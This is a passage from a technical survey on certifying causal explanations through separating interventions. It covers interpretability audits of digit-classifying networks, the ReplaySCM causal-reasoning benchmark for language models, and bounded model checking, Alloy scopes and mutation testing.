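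For continuous variables, the investigator sets a tolerance ε for disagreement and a limit η on the error of each measured result. ISS keeps the mechanisms whose predictions lie within η of the result. It stops when no permitted intervention within R makes two survivors differ by more than ε, and every survivor is then within ε of the truth. If ε is 0.05 and η is 0.01, all survivors lie within 0.02 of one another on any intervention already run. This is less than ε, so ISS never needs to repeat an intervention, and the loop must end if the number of permitted interventions is finite. Checking the stopping condition exactly requires the predictions to be linear in the unknown quantities, apart from switches that depend on whether a linear expression is positive.

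### The coloured-digit experiment

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on image networks. Each image contains three handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and each digit has a hue between green (0) and red (1). A digit is large if it is 5 or more. One digit is the pointer. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is large. (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used a similar task, in which one of four pictures picks out one of the other three.)

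In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small digits are close to green, so a network can label every image correctly using either the digits' shapes or their hues. Ordinary networks trained on these images made no held-out errors, but they disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of edits to a single digit. Hue-based labels disagree with shape-based labels about as often, which suggests that the networks learned to use hue.

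Adding more images of the same kind did not change this, but adding a few mismatched digits did. The table gives the share of single-digit edits on which the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels.

| Training images | Hue always matches size | 1% of digits have a random hue | 10% of digits have a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
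| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

The left column illustrates the observational floor, since matched images cannot determine what to do with a small red digit, however many there are. Such digits do appear in the other columns, though rarely, so larger samples help.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with a simple structure for the audit. A separate small network processes each digit and ends in a single unit, whose value between −1 and 1 they call a percept. A router selects the right digit's percept if the pointer's percept is above 0 and the left digit's otherwise. The output is σ(γZ + β), where Z is the selected percept, γ and β are constants, and σ converts any number into a probability.

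The auditor knows this structure and has to find out how each percept depends on size and hue. A log of 3,000 observed images determines γ and β and limits the percepts at the observed hues, but it leaves 69 of the 72 percept values in a candidate explanation free or only loosely bounded.

The auditor has two sets of permitted interventions. The visual set allows changing a digit's hue, at a cost equal to the change, or swapping the digit for one of the other size, at a cost of 1. The white-box set also allows overwriting the pointer's percept, at a cost of half the change. Overwriting the percept adapts the interchange interventions of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which test whether changing part of a network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in a causal model. The result of every intervention is the network's output probability, and the tolerance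 is 0.05.

The study covered 18 networks and 10 observed images for each:

- Nine networks learned from images in which hue matched size always, 90% of the time or 50% of the time, with three seeds for each.
- Six had percepts trained to follow a known random mixture of shape and hue.
- Three were "bypass" networks, whose router takes no input from the pointer's percept, so that no candidate explanation describes them correctly.

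Held-out accuracy was a poor indicator of what the networks had learned. Excluding the bypass networks, networks trained on images where hue always matched size scored highest, at 100%. Yet for those networks, the intended explanation, in which percepts depend on shape, was off by more than the tolerance on 32% of visual interventions with a cost of at most 1.

The next table gives averages per image for visual interventions with R = 0.5, excluding the bypass networks. Random separating picks at random from the interventions on which survivors disagree, while random probing picks from all permitted interventions.

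| Networks | Interventions by ISS | Cost of ISS | Cost of random separating | Cost of random probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue always matched size | 7.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 34.4 |
| Matched 90% of the time | 13.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 43.1 |
| Matched 50% of the time | 21.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 38.0 |
| Known mixture | 13.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 27.1 |
| All 15 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 33.9 |

Each image had about 212 permitted interventions within this radius, so 13.6 results were enough to predict roughly 200 others. Most of the reduction comes from skipping interventions on which the candidates already agree. Choosing the lowest-cost remaining intervention lowers the cost only from 5.3 to 4.0. Networks that rely on shape needed more interventions because their percepts vary with handwriting, so the log constrains them less even at familiar hues.

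The candidate class contained the true percepts for 144 of the images (96%). Testing every combination of the three selection rules, two sets of interventions and two radii on those images took 1,728 runs. Every run ended in a certificate, and every certificate was correct when the researchers ran all the interventions it covered. Since the theorem guarantees this, the runs mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. On the remaining images, where the log's limits had excluded a true percept, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

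A simpler version of the study used only pure red and pure green ink, which leaves 64 candidate explanations. ISS never needed more than six visual interventions, which equals log₂64, to certify a radius of 2. Those interventions changed 8.6 variables on average, while a method that knew the true explanation in advance and only had to rule out its rivals would have changed 7.0. All 53,496 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates ended in correct certificates.

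These networks are much easier to audit than ordinary ones because each percept is a single unit in a known place. In most networks, the equivalent information is spread over many units, and an auditor would first have to find it. Each certificate covers edits to only one image, so auditing another image requires a new certificate.

### Void certificates

If the candidate class does not contain the truth, ISS can still stop and issue a certificate, which Khanzadeh and colleagues call void if it is wrong. This happens with the bypass networks, where the pointer percept and the router both depend on the pointer's hue, but the router gets it through a separate encoder. The two agree on every observed image, so the candidate class fits the log perfectly.

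With visual interventions, ISS certified the behaviour of these networks correctly, because a router that depends on the pointer's hue is among the candidates. With white-box interventions, the certificates failed, because every candidate predicts that overwriting the pointer's percept can change which digit the router selects, but doing so has no effect on these networks. At R = 1, 97% of the white-box runs ended in a void certificate. At R = 0.5, 37% did, partly because the changes allowed at that R can lower a percept from 1 to 0, which should switch the route, but can't raise one from −1 to above 0.

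ISS did not find the error because it runs only interventions on which survivors disagree. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about what overwriting the percept would do, so ISS never tested it. The preference for easier interventions did not cause the failure. In the red-and-green study with R = 2, choosing at random among separating interventions also produced a void certificate in every white-box run on a bypass network.

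When results are yes or no, ISS can't detect a wrong class. A separating intervention has at least one survivor that predicts yes and at least one that predicts no, so either result matches some survivor and the version space never becomes empty.

An intervention that involves the shared error may even lead to further errors. In one red-and-green run, ISS was trying to determine a bypass network's percept of the left digit while the pointer was selecting the right digit. Every candidate predicted that flipping the pointer's percept would select the left digit, so ISS flipped it and then edited that digit. The output stayed at 1 under two different edits because the network was still using the right digit. ISS therefore inferred that the left percept is 1 if the digit is either large or red, when it actually depended on colour alone.

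Methods that choose data by expected information have the same weakness. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes occasional failures in which an adaptive method keeps choosing similar experiments. The method's measure of uncertainty covers the models under consideration but not the possibility that all of them are wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that such methods use the model twice, first to choose the data and then to fit them, so a wrong model class harms both stages.

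Tang and colleagues also show that the choice of data can offset some of a model class's error or add to it. Suppose the best model in the class predicts a value that is 2 too high. If training on the chosen data raises the prediction by another 1, the squared error is 9, but if it lowers the prediction by 1, the squared error is 1. Their selection rule therefore favours data that resemble the cases of interest and offset the class's error, as well as data that are informative. In their experiments, it did better than rules based only on how informative the data were.

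### Checking a certificate at random

Khanzadeh and colleagues' remedy is a validation phase. After ISS stops, the investigator runs randomly chosen interventions within R that ISS did not use. A single result that contradicts the surviving models refutes the class. If none does, the certificate is formally no stronger, because it already covered those interventions on the assumption that the class was right.

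Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates from the bypass networks at R = 1. Random probing alone refuted the class in 97% of runs, using about three times the resources of ISS. For networks that the class did describe, random probing with the same interventions and radius used almost 50 times the resources of ISS. Running ISS first and then a limited number of random checks is a reasonable compromise, though it left nearly a third of the void certificates unrefuted in this experiment.

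*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for rules about sequences of events, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery before the next pickup". The program keeps all the formulas that fit the data and gets a teacher's label for a sequence on which two of them disagree. When the class of candidate formulas contained the right one and the program compared all those that still fit, it found a formula equivalent to the right one in all 180 runs.

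The teacher could also give hints. Wrong hints did no harm to the final answer if they only changed the order in which the program compared rivals, but those that removed formulas from the search cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%, because the program stopped as soon as the remaining formulas agreed. At least one of these failures would not matter in practice, since the formula returned differed from the right one only on an empty sequence.

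Roy and Huang tried random checks on a different kind of failure, in which the program had compared only three rivals at a time and stopped too early. When any sequence of events was possible, 60 random tests caught all 44 wrong formulas. In simulated environments, where only some sequences can occur, 60 tests caught 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests caught 21. The formulas they missed gave a wrong answer on at most about 0.2% of random runs, so the tests seldom included a sequence that would expose them.

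Random interventions can also provide a different kind of certificate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calculates a confidence interval for how well an explanation matches a network on average over a stated distribution of interventions. The interval remains valid even if the auditor watches the results come in or directs the sampling towards suspected failures. Because the method compares one explanation directly with the network, it does not need a candidate class that contains the truth. But an explanation could match well on average and still be wrong about every intervention on one unit, if the distribution rarely includes that unit.

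## A counterexample audit of a causal-reasoning benchmark

Khanzadeh and colleagues could certify their results because a program could search their whole candidate class. Certifying results is much harder when a language model may answer with a formula of any length, as in ReplaySCM, a benchmark Batzoglou published in May 2026. Models must work out a system's mechanisms from tables of experimental results. While building the benchmark, Batzoglou repeatedly searched for wrong answers that fit the tables and added experiments to eliminate them.

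### The task

Each problem has a hidden SCM with 6 to 10 on/off variables. Three are roots, and each of the others has a formula built from "not", "and", "or", "xor" and "iff". The model being tested gets 8 to 11 tables, called training worlds, each with 10 to 12 rows. Each world shows what happened under one intervention or none. An intervention usually sets one to three variables. The model must return a formula for every non-root variable.

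To score an answer, a program goes through each row, copies the root variables and any variables set by the intervention, computes the rest from the submitted formulas, and compares the results with the table. An answer fits if it gets every value in every training world right. The program then repeats the check on eight held-out worlds, which come from the same SCM under interventions the model never saw.

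All the variables are visible and there is no noise, so each formula can be checked separately. An answer fits the data if and only if each formula gives the recorded output in every row where no intervention set its variable. If the causal order is known, searching for rival answers therefore means checking one table at a time for unseen rows, as in the worked example with A, B, C and D.

The benchmark varies how much it reveals about the causal order. Ordered problems give the full order, and a formula may use only earlier variables. Block-order problems give only rough groups. Hidden-order problems reveal only which variables are roots, and hidden-roots problems reveal nothing about the order. There are 250 ordered and 250 hidden-order problems, and 100 of the SCMs appear in all four versions. With the variants built from those 100, the benchmark has 1,300 items.

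### How the generator removes rivals

ReplaySCM's generator makes a random SCM, simulates some worlds, then looks for formulas that fit the data but behave differently from the true ones. It uses four bounded searches and measures formula length in symbols.

| Search | Limits | What happens to the rivals it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts: short formulas for one variable | 5 symbols | New worlds must eliminate at least 75% to 95% of them, depending on the type of problem |
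| Local rivals: other formulas for one variable | 2 symbols longer than the true formula, up to 8; 2.5 seconds per variable | Up to 3 new worlds eliminate many of them |
| Stronger local audit | 4 symbols longer, up to 10; 4 seconds per variable | Counted as remaining ambiguity |
| Coordinated pairs: changes to an upstream and a downstream variable together | 3 symbols longer, up to 9; 5 upstream alternatives per variable; 120 seconds per problem | Counted as remaining ambiguity |

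To eliminate shortcuts, the generator simulates 170 to 340 possible worlds, adds the one that rules out the most remaining shortcuts, and repeats. This is the greedy rule for hitting disagreement sets.

Searching for pairs of changes matters mainly when the order is hidden, because a single change may then create a circular dependency. If the order is known and two changed formulas fit together, each also fits with the other unchanged, so a search for single changes could find either one.

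The local-rival search seems to have helped. On ordered problems made without it, five language models replayed 69% of training worlds correctly but only 52% of held-out worlds. On ordered problems made with it, they replayed 66% and 57% correctly. However, the two groups contain different SCMs, and on hidden-order problems the gap between training and held-out accuracy narrowed only from 10 points to 9.

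Even very short rivals could survive. In one ordered problem, the true rule for a variable called X2 is equivalent to "copy X7 if X4 is 1, and copy X1 otherwise". GPT-5.4 answered "X6 or X7", which has only three symbols and fits every training world. It fails in a held-out world where X4 and X6 are 1 and X7 is 0. A shortcut like this can remain because the generator does not have to eliminate every shortcut it finds.

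### Answers that fit but fail on new interventions

Batzoglou tested nine language models between February and April 2026, giving them no tools and no feedback on their answers. For comparison, Batzoglou also ran two conventional programs on the same problems. One searches directly for formulas that fit, while the other uses the statistical package bnlearn to propose parents for each variable and then fits formulas using those parents.

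The table shows results on the two full sets of 250 problems. "Passed" means an answer fitted all the training worlds and replayed all eight held-out worlds.

| System | Ordered: fitted | Ordered: passed | Hidden order: fitted | Hidden order: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 153 | 86 (56% of those that fitted) | 157 | 73 (46%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 160 | 73 (46%) | 104 | 41 (39%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 65 (66%) | 46 | 30 (65%) |
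| Direct search | 245 | 149 (61%) | 225 | 134 (60%) |
| bnlearn with formula fitting | 249 | 149 (60%) | 249 | 155 (62%) |

The conventional programs fitted nearly every ordered problem, but about 40% of the answers that fitted were wrong about at least one held-out intervention. Being better at fitting the data did not prevent these errors, because each program accepts a formula that fits without checking whether others also fit.

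Testing on held-out worlds also fails to rule out some rivals. On the 100 ordered problems that have matching hidden-order versions, 58 of GPT-5.4's answers fitted the training worlds, and 40 of those also passed on the held-out worlds. Only 31 of the 40 had the same behaviour as the true mechanisms. The other nine were rivals that agreed with the true mechanisms in all eight held-out worlds.

On one hidden-order problem, GPT-5.4 proposed a formula for X5 that fitted every training world but was wrong. The true rule, "(X3 and X6) iff (X4 or X7)", has a 16-row truth table, and GPT-5.4's formula gives a different output in three of those rows. Because the formula fitted, none of the three can have appeared in the training worlds while X5 was free to vary. A held-out world exposed the error by including one of them, the row where all four inputs are 0.

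Formula length did not reliably predict whether an answer would pass the held-out worlds. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) reports that, in a related benchmark of logical rules, compact formulas generalise far better than bloated ones that also fit. In one ReplaySCM problem, GPT-5.4 wrote 95 symbols where the true formulas have 23, and its answer replayed only three of the eight held-out worlds. But "X6 or X7" was wrong even though it was shorter than the true rule, and a 100-symbol answer from Grok 4 passed every held-out world of a problem whose true formulas have 39 symbols.

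### Adding evidence to the same problems

The 100 matched SCMs come in three versions with increasing amounts of evidence. Original has the training worlds the generator selected. Extra Worlds adds three or four more per problem. Counterexample Audit adds further worlds to eliminate every rival the searches had found, bringing the average to about 14 worlds. All three versions use the same held-out worlds.

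The extra worlds also increase pattern coverage. A pattern is a combination of values for a few variables, usually three, that precede the variable being explained in the causal order. Coverage is the share of possible patterns that appear in at least one training row where no intervention set the variable being explained.

| | Original | Extra Worlds | Counterexample Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pattern coverage | 0.895 | 0.982 | 1.0 |
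| Problems with full coverage | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| Ordered problems with a known rival | 76 | 34 | 0 |
| Hidden-order problems with a known rival | 72 | 34 | 0 |
| Language-model answers that fitted, both settings | 415 | 318 | 328 |
| Rivals among those answers | 202 | 67 | 0 |

The number of known rivals could have fallen partly because fewer answers fit. Each added world is another chance for an answer to fail, and an answer that doesn't fit can't count as a rival. Batzoglou therefore looked separately at problems that the same system had fitted in both Original and Extra Worlds. GPT-5.4 fitted 44 ordered problems in both, and its known rivals on those problems fell from 18 to 7. The bnlearn program fitted all 100 ordered problems in both, and its known rivals fell from 38 to 18.

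The control is less convincing for language models on hidden-order problems. Among the 33 problems that GPT-5.4 fitted both times, rivals fell only from 14 to 11, and among the 15 that Claude Opus 4.6 fitted both times, they fell from 5 to 4. The drop was clearer for the conventional programs here too, with the bnlearn program's rivals falling from 44 to 24 on 99 problems.

In Counterexample Audit, every language-model answer that fitted the training worlds also passed all the held-out worlds. All 328 answers behaved like the true mechanisms, so they could not have failed when replayed on the held-out worlds, and their passing is not separate evidence.

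### The cost of hiding the order

Counting rivals also changes how the scores compare. Each cell in the next table gives the number of answers that fitted the training worlds, with the number of those that matched the true mechanisms in brackets.

| Model | Original, ordered | Original, hidden order | Counterexample Audit, ordered | Counterexample Audit, hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (31) | 62 (26) | 53 (53) | 43 (43) |
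| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 (27) | 28 (13) | 46 (46) | 30 (30) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 (29) | 11 (11) | 30 (30) | 21 (21) |
| All nine models | 254 (135) | 161 (78) | 191 (191) | 137 (137) |

In Original, GPT-5.4 found the true mechanisms less often when the order was hidden. It appears to do slightly better with the order hidden, but more of those answers were rivals. With the known rivals removed, it fits 53 ordered problems and 43 hidden-order ones.

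Hiding the order could make a problem harder because the data no longer determine the answer, or because the model has more possibilities to search through. Ambiguity alone would not reduce how many of the models' answers fit the data, since a rival answer fits as well as the true one. In Extra Worlds, where both versions of a problem have identical tables, the nine models fitted 186 ordered problems and 132 hidden-order ones. The gap remained in Counterexample Audit, although the added worlds in that test can differ between the two versions. The bnlearn program fitted all 100 problems in both settings, so a fitting answer could be found from the tables every time.

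GPT-5.4 solved one problem only when it was given the order of the variables. The order shows that X1 comes after X2, so X1 cannot be a cause of X2. Without the order, GPT-5.4 used X1 in its formula for X2 because X1 was correlated with one of the real causes. That answer reproduced only 56% of the training worlds.

Models often found most of the causal structure without getting all of it right. On the full hidden-order set, GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 on a measure that combines the share of true parents it found with the share of its proposed parents that were right, but it identified every variable's parents correctly in only 28% of problems. It did much worse when the roots were also hidden, fitting 8 of the 100 problems, compared with 90 for the bnlearn program and 95 for the direct search.

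### Asking for a rival directly

In the Alternative-SCM task, the model receives an SCM that fits the training worlds and must produce a different one that also fits. It must also name a single-variable intervention that separates the two and give root values for which the results differ. The task covers steps 2 and 3 of the refinement loop, with step 1 already done.

For one problem, GPT-5.4 received an SCM in which X6 and X7 each had the formula "X1 xor X2". It created an alternative by replacing the formula for X6 with "copy X7". The two SCMs agree as long as X7 follows its formula. To separate them, GPT-5.4 chose an intervention that sets X7 to 1, with root values that make X1 and X2 equal, so that X6 is 0 in the supplied SCM and 1 in the alternative. It had failed to infer an SCM for the same problem from the tables alone.

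Most models did much better at this than at finding an SCM themselves. The table gives the percentage of the 100 matched problems each model solved.

| Model | Ordered: infer an SCM that fits | Ordered: find a rival and separate it | Hidden order: infer an SCM that fits | Hidden order: find a rival and separate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 73% | 28% | 70% |
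| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 92% | 11% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 31% | 89% | 15% | 87% |

The models usually made small edits. For every model with more than a handful of successes, 91% to 100% of the successful alternatives changed just one variable's mechanism. Such an edit only has to change the output in a row that the training worlds never included, and the rest of the SCM can stay the same. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models could find a rival with a very different structure.

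The edits were also less common where the data allowed fewer of them. In hidden-order problems, successful answers changed only 5% of the variables in the first layer below the roots, compared with 27% in the next layer. First-layer variables depend only on the three roots, so their tables have at most eight rows, which a few worlds can fill.

Each success is a pair of different SCMs that fit the same worlds, so these results also show that nearly all the Original problems were ambiguous. GPT-5.4 found such a pair for 96 of the ordered problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found one for 95 of the hidden-order problems. In the audit, only 76 and 72 of the source problems, respectively, had known rivals. The audit missed many ambiguous problems because its main searches looked for any answer that fits, which is often the true one.

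Batzoglou labels 29 items in each setting "open-ended", apparently because the audit had no suitable rival stored for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on all 29 in the hidden-order setting. The benchmark has no Alternative-SCM items for Counterexample Audit, so nobody has reported how often models can find a rival there when asked for one directly. That would be a more demanding test than asking them to solve the problems again.

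### Which of the final answers are new evidence

Batzoglou kept adding worlds until no known rival fitted, which partly explains why Counterexample Audit found none. The detailed specification lists two sources for those rivals: the answers that language models and the direct search had given in Extra Worlds, and a sweep that ran the bnlearn program with 50 random seeds for each problem and setting.

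The sweep therefore provides no independent evidence, because new worlds eliminated whatever rivals it found. The language models' final answers do, because the models answered the new prompts afresh and, by this account, nobody had chosen the worlds to eliminate those particular answers. None of the 328 answers that fitted were rivals, whereas about 69 would have been if rivals had been as common as in Extra Worlds. The direct search, which also seems to have run again on the new worlds, fitted 95 problems in each setting without producing a rival.

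The 328 answers come disproportionately from easier problems. GPT-5.4 fitted more problems than any other language model, but only 53 of the ordered ones and 43 of the hidden-order ones. An answer that fails to fit doesn't show whether a rival exists, and the models may have failed most often on the SCMs where rivals are hardest to rule out. How much confidence a count of zero deserves depends partly on statistics and partly on which rivals the searches could have found.

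The number of ambiguous problems an audit finds depends on which searcher it uses. Of the 76 ordered problems with a known rival in Original, the language models and the conventional programs both found one for 28, the language models alone for 34, and the programs alone for 14. An audit that used only the programs would have found 42 ambiguous problems instead of 76.

### What full coverage leaves open

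Full pattern coverage is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to only three earlier variables at a time (occasionally four). It would still have exposed GPT-5.4's wrong formula for X5. Two of the three rows where that formula is wrong have X3 = 1, X4 = 1 and X6 = 0, so any world with this pattern that left X5 free would have contradicted the formula.

When a rule has four inputs, a different rule can still fit the data after every three-variable pattern has appeared. Suppose the inputs are P, Q, R and S, and the training rows include only the eight combinations with an even number of 1s. Any three inputs take all eight of their possible patterns, but S equals "P xor Q xor R" in every row. If that formula is the true rule, "copy S" fits every training row and is wrong in all eight missing rows. ReplaySCM's worlds are unlikely to produce rows like these, but covering every three-variable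 pattern does not rule it out.

Rivals must exist in the largest problems. In an ordered problem with ten variables, the formula for the last variable can use the other nine, which have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of values. The longest Counterexample Audit prompts have 23 worlds with at most 12 rows each, so they show at most 276 combinations and leave out at least 236. Reversing the true rule's output for one missing combination gives a rival that fits all the data.

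Such a rival would normally be long and contrived, and a sensible investigator might exclude it. Excluding it means adopting a smaller candidate class, such as rules with at most four inputs, and checking uniqueness within that class. This check would be easy for ordered problems, because nine earlier variables give only 126 sets of four, and a program could build a 16-row table for each set from the training rows. It would find a rival whenever a set produced no contradictions but either lacked one of the true inputs or left a row empty. If no set met these conditions, the rule would be unique in that class. Batzoglou does not report such a check.

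Extra worlds add evidence, but they also lengthen the prompt and give the model more values to match, which complicates the comparison between versions. The number of answers that fitted fell from 415 in Original to 328 in Counterexample Audit, while the number that matched the true mechanisms rose from 213 to 328. Longer prompts could explain some of the fall, but they do not obviously explain the rise. Batzoglou acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of added evidence from that of prompt length. Adding worlds that repeat known patterns would help show how much length matters on its own, because they would lengthen the prompt without supplying much new evidence.

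### Later work on choosing experiments

As of early December 2026, the only published ReplaySCM scores appear to be for models from the spring, working without tools. A model that can run code could write its own search program, and the two conventional programs show how well such searches can fit these problems. But the model might not then look for rival mechanisms.

The models tested in ReplaySCM also never choose an experiment and see its result. Batzoglou lists this as a next step, and other groups have since built tests and methods that include it. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) gives language models a limited number of interventions and asks them to recover a causal graph. The best model scored 31.7% on a measure that combines the share of true arrows it found with the share of its arrows that were right. A classical algorithm that chose interventions greedily scored 42.7%,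 and a random baseline scored 23.6%.

*EvoSCM* (2026) comes closest to the refinement loop. A language model maintains several competing SCMs and picks the intervention it predicts will best distinguish them. It then compares each SCM's prediction with the result and revises the ones that predicted wrongly, preferring small changes to a mechanism over changes to the graph. Unlike ISS, EvoSCM does not track every candidate that fits the data, so even if its SCMs agree, other candidates may still fit.

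CausaLab, a simulated laboratory where agents run experiments on crystals, scores an agent's predictions separately from its causal graph. *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* reports that GPT-5.2, given only observations of six-variable systems, got 92% of the predictions right but scored 0.47 out of 1 on the graph's arrows. It also reports that agents stop experimenting long before they should.

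## Bounded searches in software verification and testing

Batzoglou's searches could only cover rival formulas up to some length, so finding none did not prove uniqueness. Engineers who check software have the same problem, because they can rarely try every input or follow a program indefinitely. In some cases, though, they can work out how far they have to search before finding no errors proves that there are none.

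### Bounded model checking

Model checking is an automated search for a way in which a system could break a rule. Bounded model checking, which dates from 1999, considers only runs of at most k steps and encodes them all in one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ))

Here s₀ to sₖ are the successive states of the system. I(s₀) requires the run to start in a permitted state, each T requires a legal step, and the last part requires at least one state to break the rule p. If a constraint solver can make the formula true, its solution is a run that breaks the rule. If it can't, no such run exists within k steps, and the engineer raises k and tries again.

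*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of two programs that must never use a shared resource at the same time. Each state of the system is written as two digits, one per program, with 1 for a program that is using the resource and 0 for one that is waiting. The system starts at 00 and can move to 01 or 10, and from either it can only return to 00. In a faulty version, it can also move from 10 to 11.

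| k | States within k steps, correct version | States within k steps, faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 00, 01, 10 | 00, 01, 10 |
| 2 | 00, 01, 10 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |

With k = 1, the search finds no fault in either version. This is enough to prove the correct version has no fault, because longer runs reach no new states, but searching one step further would have found the fault in the other version. The engineer can't distinguish the two cases using only the search result.

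*Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues) calls a number of steps a completeness threshold if a system that breaks the rule at all must break it within that many steps. For a rule that forbids certain states, one such threshold is the length of the shortest route from the start to the farthest reachable state. This threshold is 1 for the correct version and 2 for the faulty one.

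Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the rule, so engineers usually use a larger number that is easier to justify. A system with four states has a threshold of at most 3, since a shortest route never visits the same state twice. But the number of states can double with every added bit. A 20-bit counter that goes up by one from 0 takes 1,048,575 steps to reach its last value. Biere and colleagues reported that the method typically outperformed its main competitor only up to about 60 to 80 steps. They concluded that in most realistic cases it could find errors but not prove their absence.

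A method called k-induction can sometimes give a proof without reaching the threshold. It checks first that the initial k states obey the rule, and second that any k consecutive states that obey it lead only to another state that does. Take the counter from the example of abstraction refinement, which starts at 2, goes up by 2 and must never show 5, and suppose that 7 would lead to 1. With k = 1 the second check fails, because 3 obeys the rule and leads to 5, even though the counter never reaches 3. It also fails with k = 2 and k = 3, because of the sequences 1, 3 and 7, 1, 3. With k = 4 it succeeds, because only 5 leads to 7, and 5 breaks the rule. The first check succeeds too, since the counter's first four values are 2, 4, 6 and 0, so the proof is complete.

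The second check can fail even when the rule holds. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) reports that this can happen with industrial controllers whose programs carry information from one cycle to the next, in which case the tool returns "unknown".

For ordinary programs, the limit usually applies to loops. *Kani* (2026) describes a Rust checker that copies each loop's body up to a limit, then adds an "unwinding assertion" to check that the loop has finished by the last copy. If this check passes, the limit excluded no runs. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) gives the example of cryptographic code whose loops always run 256 times. If the check fails, the result covers only runs within the limit.

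Limiting the size of an input can also be harmless. A loop that reads one item past the end of an array often does so whatever the array's length, so checking one length may cover them all. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) derives a result like this for a program with two size parameters, s and n. Checking s = 2 covers every value of s, so the engineer can use the time saved to check larger values of n, though the result still holds only up to the largest n checked.

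Even a search with no effective limit on run length depends on how the engineer models the program's surroundings. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) notes that engineers can replace other parts of the software with simpler stand-ins. If a stand-in for a file reader never returns an error, the search can't find a fault that occurs only after a failed read. This has the same effect as leaving the true mechanism out of a candidate class.

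### The small-scope hypothesis

Alloy is a language for describing designs, with a tool that searches for arrangements of objects that violate a stated claim. The user sets a scope, such as at most five customers and five accounts, and the tool checks every arrangement within it. The argument for stopping at a small scope is the small-scope hypothesis, stated in *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008), that a high proportion of specification errors show up in a small scope.

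*CDDiff* (2014) applies the idea to a problem much like the search for rivals. It compares two class diagrams, which list the kinds of objects in a program and how many of each may be linked, and looks for an arrangement that one diagram allows and the other forbids. The tool finds such an arrangement if one exists within the scope. If it finds none, the diagrams may be equivalent, or they may differ only in arrangements too large for the scope.

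If one diagram lets a department have up to ten employees and the other sets no limit, the smallest arrangement that separates them has eleven employees, so a search with a scope of ten finds no difference. *CDDiff* identifies such numerical limits as the main place where the scope matters. It suggests that it might be possible to prove that a particular scope is "good enough" for certain pairs of diagrams, and that scope would then serve as a completeness threshold. Checking whether a particular example fits a diagram is simpler and needs no such proof, because the example itself determines the scope, as *Modal Object Diagrams* (2014) points out.

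Both papers adopt the small-scope hypothesis only as a suggestion that counterexamples could often be small even when the models are large. Successful searches are weak evidence for it, because a search limited to five objects can find only faults that appear with five objects. The faults found this way would make small counterexamples look typical even if many other faults needed more objects. A fairer test would be to plant known faults in a design and record the smallest scope that exposes each one.

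### Mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates a set of tests by adding faults to a program. A tool makes many altered copies of the program, called mutants, usually with one small change each. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it. Mutants that survive every test correspond to rival mechanisms that fit the data, and a new test that kills one corresponds to a separating intervention.

Suppose the program is "if x > y, return x; otherwise return y", which gives the larger of two numbers. A tool replaces ">" with each of the other five comparisons.

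| Replacement for ">" | What the mutant returns | Test x = 3, y = 1 | Test x = 1, y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ | the larger number | misses it | misses it |
| < | the smaller number | kills it | kills it |
| ≤ | the smaller number | kills it | kills it |
| = | always y | kills it | misses it |
| ≠ | always x | misses it | kills it |

The first mutant is "equivalent", meaning that no test can kill it, because when x and y are equal it makes no difference which one the program returns. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) therefore defines the mutation score as the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. The first test alone scores 3 out of 4, and the two tests together score 4 out of 4.

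Calculating this score requires knowing which mutants are equivalent, and no procedure can determine that for every program. Leaving equivalent mutants in the count makes the tests look worse than they are. The two tests above, for example, would score only 4 out of 5. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes how to avoid this problem when engineers want new tests and don't need a score. They review only tests that kill a mutant, and a mutant that some test kills can't be equivalent.

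The score also depends on the tool's mutation operators, the kinds of change it makes. If the tool only replaced ">" with "<", the first test alone would score 100%. The mutants with "<" and "≤" behave identically, and counting them once would reduce the first test's score from 3 out of 4 to 2 out of 3. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026) warns that such duplicates can inflate a score, and that different tools can give the same tests different scores. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) reports that researchers typically treat a score above 80% as good and above 90% as exceptional, but those figures are hard to interpret without the list of operators.

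A perfect score doesn't rule out rivals that the operators can't produce. For example, a program that returns the larger number, capped at 100, passes both tests, but changing the comparison can't produce it. According to *Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026), many tools deliberately use a small set of operators to save time. This further narrows the class of rivals they can produce.

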